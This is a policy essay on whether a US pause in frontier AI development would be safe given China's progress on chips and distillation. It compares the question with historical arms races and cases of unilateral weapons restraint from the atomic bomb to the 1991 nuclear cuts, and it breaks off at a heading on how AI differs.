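By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours. That gives Washington some control over how fast China could move during an American pause. Washington's recent limits on renting chips abroad have reportedly forced the Chinese company Zhipu to postpone releases. Together with new barriers to distillation, these limits could widen the American lead to nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware. But DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, and Epoch AI is much less sure about the longer term than about the next two or three years. A one-year pause would therefore be safer for the United States than a five-year one.

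If defences against distillation hold, delaying releases would do less to slow China, because it would already be learning little from the released models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the actions it takes when it writes and tests software on a customer's computer, and a rival can train on those actions. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

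Losing access to American models could also push Chinese companies to do more of their own research. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thinks distillation can keep closing the gap but is unlikely to let a company surpass the leader. A company that does its own research instead may fall further behind at first, but an American halt would then slow it less.

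**Self-improving AI.** Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to gain more from AI that speeds up AI research, which could widen their lead. A leader that gave up such research for safety would lose that advantage. If the follower reached the same stage during the pause, it could advance much faster than its past progress suggests. Theft would be especially damaging at this point. IFP expects foreign governments to try to steal any American model that can fully automate AI research, since they could use it to train their own.

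China's other strengths probably matter less during a pause. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that abundant electricity cannot make up for missing chips, and that Chinese talent is not returning home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People in Washington told Qian that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say clearly how large it would have to be, so any lead can seem too small to risk.

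### What Chinese officials and companies say

The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal for a slower pace a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, an analyst interviewed in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. China also argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice. These statements do not show whether China would speed up, carry on or slow down if the Americans stopped.

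Chinese companies expect to keep closing the gap with American ones. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that China would match then-current American models by early 2027, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long", though he had said earlier in the year that the gap might be widening. Chinese policymakers may care less about the most advanced models than these companies do. According to Brookings, they focus more on making AI efficient and getting people to use it, so they might not treat an American halt as a chance to take the lead.

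China has also slowed its own companies before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. Those rules mostly concerned political content. Sheehan thinks the same system could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks if the Communist Party came to see them as an equal threat.

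## Weapons races driven by fear of a rival

Nobody knows what China would do if the United States stopped developing AI, so people in both countries act on guesses. Governments in earlier arms races also guessed at what their rivals were doing, and historians can now check some of those guesses.

### The race against a German bomb

Physicists who had fled Hitler's Europe urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had several of the world's best nuclear physicists. But in 1942 German officials decided against an all-out bomb programme, and their scientists never built a working reactor. McGeorge Bundy, once President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" had spurred Roosevelt to seek the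 bomb.

The Americans building the atomic bomb took years to learn that Germany was not close to having one. According to an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They apparently made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that German work was still at an early stage.

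The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

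Rotblat later asked other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany why they had stayed. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure had little chance of influencing them.

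The fear of Germany was reasonable in 1941, when nobody in London or Washington could rule out a German atomic bomb. By December 1944 that fear no longer justified the Manhattan Project, but the project continued with other aims. The United States tested its first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered and then dropped two on Japan, which had never been a serious competitor in building one.

The project also helped to start the next race. A 1995 article in The New York Review of Books, reviewing David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, tells how the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report saying that a bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a small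 programme that year and a crash programme after Hiroshima. He did not expect an early war, but he feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.

### The committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years, but the test still shocked most officials. Some wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, in which an atomic explosion would ignite a much larger fusion reaction. The debate that followed is the closest historical precedent for the argument over whether to race to build AI.

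The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and noted that adding more fuel would make the explosion as large as desired. All eight members present agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and supported research on using a little fusion to make atomic bombs more efficient.

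They disagreed about whether restraint should depend on the Soviet Union. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment. Their annex to the report called the Super a possible "weapon of genocide" and said that nobody should ever produce it. In reply to the argument that the Russians might build one, they said that an American programme would not deter them, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. They also argued that the United States, by holding back, could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

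The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that starting to develop it would be wrong, and to invite other countries to pledge not to build it either. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others could probably detect the test. If another country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

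The majority favored unilateral restraint, while Fermi and Rabi's position was closer to conditional restraint. Both positions relied on the existing stockpile to make waiting safe. An AI developer that gave up its lead would not have that protection.

The committee's opposition may also have stemmed partly from doubts about whether the weapon would work. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer said that the report would have had a different tone if the committee had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951, when a workable design appeared. Time's *National Affairs* quotes him as saying that the opposition was never meant to be "unqualified and permanent", although he admitted signing the statement that the bomb should never be produced.

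### Truman's decision

Advocates of the Super, as the hydrogen bomb was known, thought the Soviet Union would build it sooner or later. York writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that they believed restraint would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Truman that Soviet possession of the bomb without American possession "would be intolerable", and that a unilateral American decision not to develop the bomb would not stop others from doing so.

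The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two against the project. Truman then appointed the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman to advise him. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. Bundy, who thought highly of Oppenheimer, says that neither man ever gave a solid reason for expecting it.

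On 31 January 1950 the three advisers recommended that Truman go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb. By Bundy's account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, was told that they could, and said, "We have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes. The public had discussed the question almost not at all, because it was secret. Even George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser on the subject, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had.

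### What the Soviet Union was doing

Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before August 1953. It nevertheless assumed, correctly, that the programme existed. Soviet theorists had studied the hydrogen bomb since 1946, after intelligence about early American work interested them in it. The Americans had given that work a low priority, however, and their early design was a dead end.

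Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* uses closed Russian archives to show how Moscow reacted to Truman's announcement. Within four days, a Soviet committee discussed speeding up its own programme, and on 26 February the government ordered a bomb equivalent to a million tons of TNT. Fear of the United States was not the only motive. That July, Soviet designers concluded that they could build a very powerful fission-only bomb quite quickly, but decided it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because fusion offered virtually unlimited energy.

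The main tests came in this order:

| Date | Country | Device | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true superbomb, not yet a usable weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a large fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake", partly fusion and limited in size | 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a superbomb that could easily be made to fit an aircraft | 15 megatons |
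| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet superbomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

The United States tested a superbomb three years before the Soviet Union did, but its lead in testing one that an aircraft could carry was less than 21 months.

### What waiting would have cost

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, asked in 1975 what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example, and that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and begun a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953.

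In York's "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union still tests its superbomb in November 1955, and the United States tests its own between September 1955 and April 1956, anywhere from two months earlier to five months later. York thought the later American programme would have moved at least as fast as the real one because it would have had better computers and results from smaller fusion experiments. A few months would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal took years and the United States had more production capacity. In the meantime, it would have had its stock of atomic bombs, including one as powerful as the Soviet Layer Cake.

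York thought it more likely that, without an American superbomb to show that a better design existed, Soviet scientists would not have tested theirs until 1957 or 1958, and the United States would have stayed well ahead.

American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet superbomb without preventing it. York suggested that Soviet scientists may have learned from the fallout of the American Mike test, but Holloway reports that they learned nothing of interest from it. According to Goncharov, the later Bravo test finally convinced them that the Americans had found an effective method, and they worked out the same principle within about two months. However, some of them had begun looking for a two-stage design in 1952, before Mike.

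Andrei Sakharov, who devised the Layer Cake and helped find the later design, was sure that Stalin would not have reciprocated. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have exploited it either way. Eisenhower and Sagdeev note in *Sakharov in His Own Words* that he felt closer to Edward Teller, the bomb's leading American advocate, than to Oppenheimer. According to Amok Dispatch, Holloway also doubts in his book that someone as suspicious as Stalin would have responded to restraint. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and took no part in Stalin's decisions, but his view fits how quickly the Soviet government acted.

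If Sakharov was right, the majority's hope of setting an example was misplaced. That would not weaken York's argument, which already assumes that the Soviet Union would go ahead. A country can safely wait for its rival if it can see the rival's progress in time, catch up before the rival has many weapons, and defend itself in the meantime. The United States could probably have done all three in 1950.

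Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought that no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had seemed to break through first. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers gave him, building a hydrogen bomb or renouncing it alone. But they never offered him a third option, based on Fermi and Rabi's idea, of proposing that neither country test a fusion weapon. Theoretical research could have continued under such an agreement, and each side could have detected a violation from outside the other's territory. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, but it troubled him that neither government ever asked the other.

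### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a similar rocket. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" that would leave the country open to a surprise attack, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

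American intelligence estimates changed greatly within a few years:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected or reported |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

The early estimates mostly described what Soviet industry could produce if it tried. The Soviet Union had chosen to build few of its first ICBMs, which were clumsy and slow to fuel, and wait for better ones. U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the country to show how many missiles it had. Spy satellites began returning pictures in August 1960, and a year later analysts could see that the missile gap was heavily in America's favour. By then the United States had several dozen ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines and a much larger bomber force.

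The American build-up continued anyway. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that period, said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Khrushchev's bluff also harmed the Soviet Union by helping to provoke a build-up it could not yet match. In 1962 he tried to narrow the real gap by secretly placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs in large numbers, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

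In this case, a false belief about a race helped produce a real one. The Soviet Union did eventually build the missile force that Americans had feared, though almost a decade later than predicted, so it does not follow that the United States could safely have ignored Soviet missiles.

### The naval race that Britain won

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not dare to fight it, since even a victory could leave the British navy too weak to face other powers. Britain depended on imported food and had only a small army, so its leaders regarded naval supremacy as a matter of survival. The race intensified after 1906, when Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own.

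Britain's new Liberal government also slowed its warship building, partly to save money and partly to encourage disarmament talks, and ordered only two large modern warships in 1908. That year Germany raised its rate to four a year. In 1909 the British government warned that Germany might have 17 such ships by the spring of 1912, and the leader of the opposition thought it might have 21 or more. Crowds demanded eight new ships at once, and the government agreed to build them. Germany had nine in the spring of 1912.

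The British were wrong about the speed of German building but right that Germany was challenging them at sea. Their response worked. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers in service and Germany had about 17. Britain could better afford the race. Germany also had to prepare to fight France and Russia on land, so in 1912 it began shifting money back to its army. During the war, the British fleet kept most German ships in port and blockaded German trade.

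Britain won the naval race only in the sense that it stayed ahead, which neither gave it the power to dictate to Germany nor prevented war. The rivalry had pushed Britain closer to France and Russia, leaving Germany more isolated than before. Historians disagree about how much the race contributed to the war, since it had slowed by 1914 and the immediate crisis began in the Balkans. But Tirpitz's plan clearly failed, because it made an enemy of a country that Germany could not outbuild.

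### Whether arms races cause wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace compared 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) led to war. Of the other 71, only three (4 per cent) did. The difference appeared to show that arms races are extremely dangerous.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, so that two very large wars supplied many of his examples. Paul Diehl counted the cases again in 1983, treating such wars as single events and measuring military build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without a mutual build-up. Susan Sample re-examined the question in 1997 and did find a link between arms races and war, though it was weaker once states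 had nuclear weapons. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) looked for arms races among long-standing rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute, and found that these races made both disputes and wars more likely.

Even a strong correlation would not prove that races cause wars, because states that expect to fight also arm themselves. A hypothetical example has 100 pairs of hostile states and 100 pairs of friendly ones. Among the hostile pairs, 80 per cent race and half go to war, whether they race or not. Among the friendly pairs, 10 per cent race and 2 per cent go to war. Racing has no effect on war in this example, yet about 45 per cent of the racing pairs fight, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Studies that compare only rivals reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because some rivals are more hostile than others.

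Charles Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), argues that the danger of an arms race depends on whether the state had a better option than arming. If a state faces a dangerous rival and would be less safe without new weapons, arming is rational, and any war that follows may be due to the threat that made it arm. If restraint would have made the state safer, arming adds to the danger by worsening the security dilemma. States can make this mistake because they misjudge their opponents, or because domestic military services and industries benefit from the spending.

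By this standard, Britain had good reason to build its battleships and Germany did not. The American missile build-up was larger than it needed to be, though officials in 1958 had much less evidence than historians do. If York is right, the United States could have delayed its hydrogen bomb without much harm to its military position, even though its fears about the Soviet programme were correct. So a rival's decision to build a weapon is not always enough reason to build it immediately.

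These cases are a poor guide to how often fear is mistaken, because they are famous races in which at least one side chose to race. They leave out weapons that a country gave up or never built, where restraint might have worked better or failed more badly.

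## Unilateral restraint in weapons history

Between 1958 and 1996, several governments stopped testing, building or keeping a weapon before any rival had promised to do the same. In one case the rival followed within eight days, in another it ignored the offer for more than a year, and in a third it signed a treaty and secretly broke it.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its programme to develop diseases as weapons, whatever other countries did. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and continued only defensive research.

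The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons, because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued that such a cheap weapon would mainly help poorer countries threaten rich ones, so a nuclear power would gain if nobody had it.

Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

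That programme grew to 40 to 50 research and production sites and a test island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were ready to start producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. In 1989 the director of one institute defected and told the British and Americans about the programme. They pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that it existed. His Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

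The documents behind the Soviet decision are still secret. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs it mainly from interviews with former weapons scientists, and can date it no more precisely than 1969 to 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which the Soviet Union was far behind. Scientists remember him saying that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought germ weapons were pointless compared with nuclear ones. Both men could argue that the Americans were bound to use genetic engineering for weapons. Soviet officers found this easy to believe because they were used to copying American military technology.

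Nixon's halt did little to change Soviet officials' minds. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. Seeing an empty building could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere, and Smirnov probably told his colleagues that it had moved to companies and universities. The FBI and the US Army had added to the suspicion by using a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas links this deception to a large increase in Soviet anthrax production. But Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

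The United States lost little by stopping its germ weapons programme. Continuing would probably not have deterred the Soviet Union, which had begun its own programme in 1928, when no other country had one, and kept it throughout the years of the American programme. Soviet germ weapons could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. The United States lost more by accepting a treaty without inspections, because the treaty encouraged its allies to think that a threat they still faced had gone. Ending the programme also removed the risk of an accident at home like the one in Sverdlovsk in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant and killed more than 60 people who lived or worked nearby.

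American restraint could not undo discoveries Americans had already made. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed ideas visible in the American programme before 1969, partly because the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details.

### Halts in nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited others to follow. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans and the British tested all summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. By early November all three had stopped while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban.

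This halt rested on public statements alone. President Eisenhower said at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing its decision, the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest explosion ever made. It had evidently prepared for them during the halt. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later but was not ready to begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962. President Kennedy said that the country would never again offer a halt without inspections.

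In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced new talks on a test ban. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that he had wanted to make a positive speech because he sensed growing discouragement about any settlement of the cold war. His restraint was conditional, but he began it without waiting for other states to promise the same. This was safe because other countries could detect the fallout from atmospheric tests, and because the United States had just completed its own series and could go on testing underground.

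The Soviet press printed the speech in full. In July, negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and the two governments also set up a direct line between their capitals. Other steps followed, including cuts to military budgets, troop numbers in central Europe and production of material for bombs. Khrushchev called this a policy of "reciprocal example". Russia Matters notes that the two sides consulted informally about each step but did not negotiate the details or verify the results.

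In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world trial of Osgood's GRIT strategy. He found that each side usually answered the other's gestures, but most gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily, and neither side gave up anything it could not get back. By autumn the exchange had slowed, partly because its pace alarmed America's allies and some Americans. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* adds that Etzioni overlooked further steps under President Johnson, so the exchange lasted longer than his study suggests.

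The 1963 treaty curbed nuclear tests that other countries could see and that put fallout into everyone's milk, including in the countries doing the testing. It did not stop the development of nuclear weapons, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. Those later tests were all underground.

Gorbachev made a larger offer in 1985. From 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests, including those underground, and asked the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, that nobody could verify a ban well enough, and that the United States had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing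 in February 1987, after almost 19 months.

The testing halt delayed Soviet weapons work but did not endanger the country's security, because it still had tens of thousands of warheads. The halt also had some effect in the United States. In 1986 the Soviet government let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main test site, which weakened the argument that a ban could not be verified. That August the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, although the measure never became law.

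In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to nuclear testing. Kazakhstan had already closed the main Soviet test site. This time the US Congress responded by imposing a nine-month halt, against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992. President Clinton extended the halt, even though China went on testing until 1996 and France carried out a final series in 1995 and 1996.

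China's tests did not threaten the American position because the United States had so much more testing experience. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) lists 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union and Russia, and 45 for China. American laboratories now rely on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too and could catch up. A shared halt therefore preserves the leader's advantage, which may be why followers are slower to accept one.

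### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-based tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons for battlefield use) and remove others from its ships. He set no conditions but challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev did so on 5 October, and Yeltsin extended the Russian commitments in January 1992. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

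NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. The weapons destroyed included some 2,100 American artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. The whole American stockpile fell by almost half in four years, from 21,392 warheads to 10,979. Part of that cut came from the 1991 START treaty, but most came from Bush's initiative. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, writes that the United States has never made another numerical cut as large in so short a time.

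Both governments had their own reasons to want fewer of these weapons. American artillery shells in Germany had little purpose once Soviet forces were leaving eastern Europe. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* explains that Bush also worried whether the Kremlin could keep control of its arsenal. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, Moscow shared this worry and was most concerned about tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where the Soviet Union was breaking up. Bush's offer gave Gorbachev a way to withdraw them without seeming to retreat.

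The pledges were not legally binding and included no inspections, so nobody outside Russia knows exactly how fully it kept them. In 1996 a Russian official said that the military had proposed reversing them if NATO's expansion required a military response. The United States also kept the option of reversing its cuts by storing many of the cruise missile warheads it had removed from its ships, and it did not decide to retire them until 2010.

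### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs from the late 1970s and had begun a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had them dismantled. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and in 1993 de Klerk revealed that the bombs had existed. International inspectors then checked the programme's records against its remaining uranium.

De Klerk said that South Africa no longer needed the bombs. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the weapons had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Sceptics suspect that the white government did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. On either account, the government had come to see its weapons as a liability. South Africa shows that a state can dismantle a whole arsenal on its own and later prove it. The case offers little evidence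 about how rivals respond, because no neighbour was racing to build a bomb.

Ukraine gave up far more, about 1,900 strategic warheads and thousands of tactical ones that were on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It had sent them all to Russia by June 1996. In return it got reactor fuel, financial help and a promise, signed in Budapest in December 1994, that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders and not use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

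Many people conclude that Ukraine should have kept the nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only a nuclear deterrent could reliably protect it from Russia. Others reply that Ukraine never had a working deterrent to give up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, the missiles were built to reach another continent, and Ukraine could not service the warheads by itself. To gain a working deterrent, it would have had to take control of the weapons and build a costly new industry while it was short of money and Moscow and Washington opposed it.

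Nobody can settle whether a nuclear Ukraine would have avoided invasion or suffered an earlier one. The Budapest promise was weak because it set no penalty that would outweigh what Russia could gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest consider such a penalty essential. Ukraine also handed its weapons to the state it had most reason to fear. A developer that merely paused would not be doing the equivalent unless the pause let its rival gain a decisive advantage.

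### Nuclear limits in late 2026

The nuclear test halt of the 1990s has lasted much longer than planned. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th country has recently ratified it, but it has never entered into force. The United States, for example, signed but did not ratify it. Most states have still behaved as if the treaty applied. North Korea carried out the last known test in September 2017, and in January 2026 the period since then became the longest on record without a test.

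The halt in nuclear testing is now in doubt. In October 2025, President Trump ordered American testing to begin again "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a week later President Putin told his military to prepare. In February 2026, a State Department official said the United States was ready to match the small tests it accused China and Russia of carrying out secretly. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) describes the evidence against China, a faint seismic event on 22 June 2020. The official said it was an explosion, probably muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the accusation a lie, and an American think tank found no conclusive evidence for it. The international monitoring body detected no nuclear test, but its sensors reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

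The halt on nuclear testing survived open Chinese and French tests in the 1990s but may end because of suspected tests too small to confirm. American scientists trying to improve detection blew up a tunnel with ordinary explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

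China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and announced no talks on limiting weapons (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

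### When rivals followed

The next table compares the cases in which one side moved first.

| First move | Value of the weapon to its owner | Could outsiders check the rival? | Did the rival want relief? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | High, but a test series had just ended | Large tests only | In part | Tested all summer, then stopped for almost three years |
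| Nixon ends germ weapons, 1969 | Low | No | No | Signed a ban and secretly expanded |
| Kennedy on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Moderate, with underground tests still allowed | Yes | Yes | Agreed a treaty within weeks |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Moderate | Mostly | No | Kept testing |
| Soviet test halt, 1991 | Low | Mostly | Congress did, the president did not | Stopped a year later |
| Bush on tactical weapons, 1991 | Low | Hardly | Yes | Matched it in eight days |
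| South Africa, 1989 | Low | Not applicable | It had no nuclear rival | Not applicable |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Disputed | Yes, once troops moved | No, it wanted the weapons | Took them and later invaded |

Governments mostly gave up weapons they valued little, so these cases are weak evidence for giving up something valuable, as an AI leader would have to.

A rival's own wishes predict its response to restraint better than whether that response can be verified. Moscow matched Bush's cuts, although nobody could inspect them, because it was afraid of losing control of its own warheads. The Reagan administration ignored a test halt that sensors could largely confirm because it wanted to keep testing. In the Soviet biological programme, influential people wanted the money and the weapons regardless of what the Americans did. Verification still affected whether the side that had stopped could tell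 an honest response from a false one, which Kennedy could do but Nixon's successors could not.

A first move seems most likely to work when the rival already has a reason to slow down and needs political cover to do it. The rival's motives can also change. Reagan's government refused to join a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1985, but Congress imposed one in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. An offer that fails may therefore be worth repeating, if the side making it can wait without too much risk.

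Eight cases are too few to support a firm rule, and these eight are not a fair sample. Writers on disarmament remember Kennedy's speech because it worked, while many smaller gestures that nobody answered have probably been forgotten. Successful restraint can also be overlooked, because when a country never starts a weapons programme and no rival takes advantage, there is no event to study. Two of the favourable responses, the American test halt of 1992 and Gorbachev's answer to Bush, came around the end of the Cold War, when tension between the superpowers was falling anyway, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

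### How AI differs from these weapons

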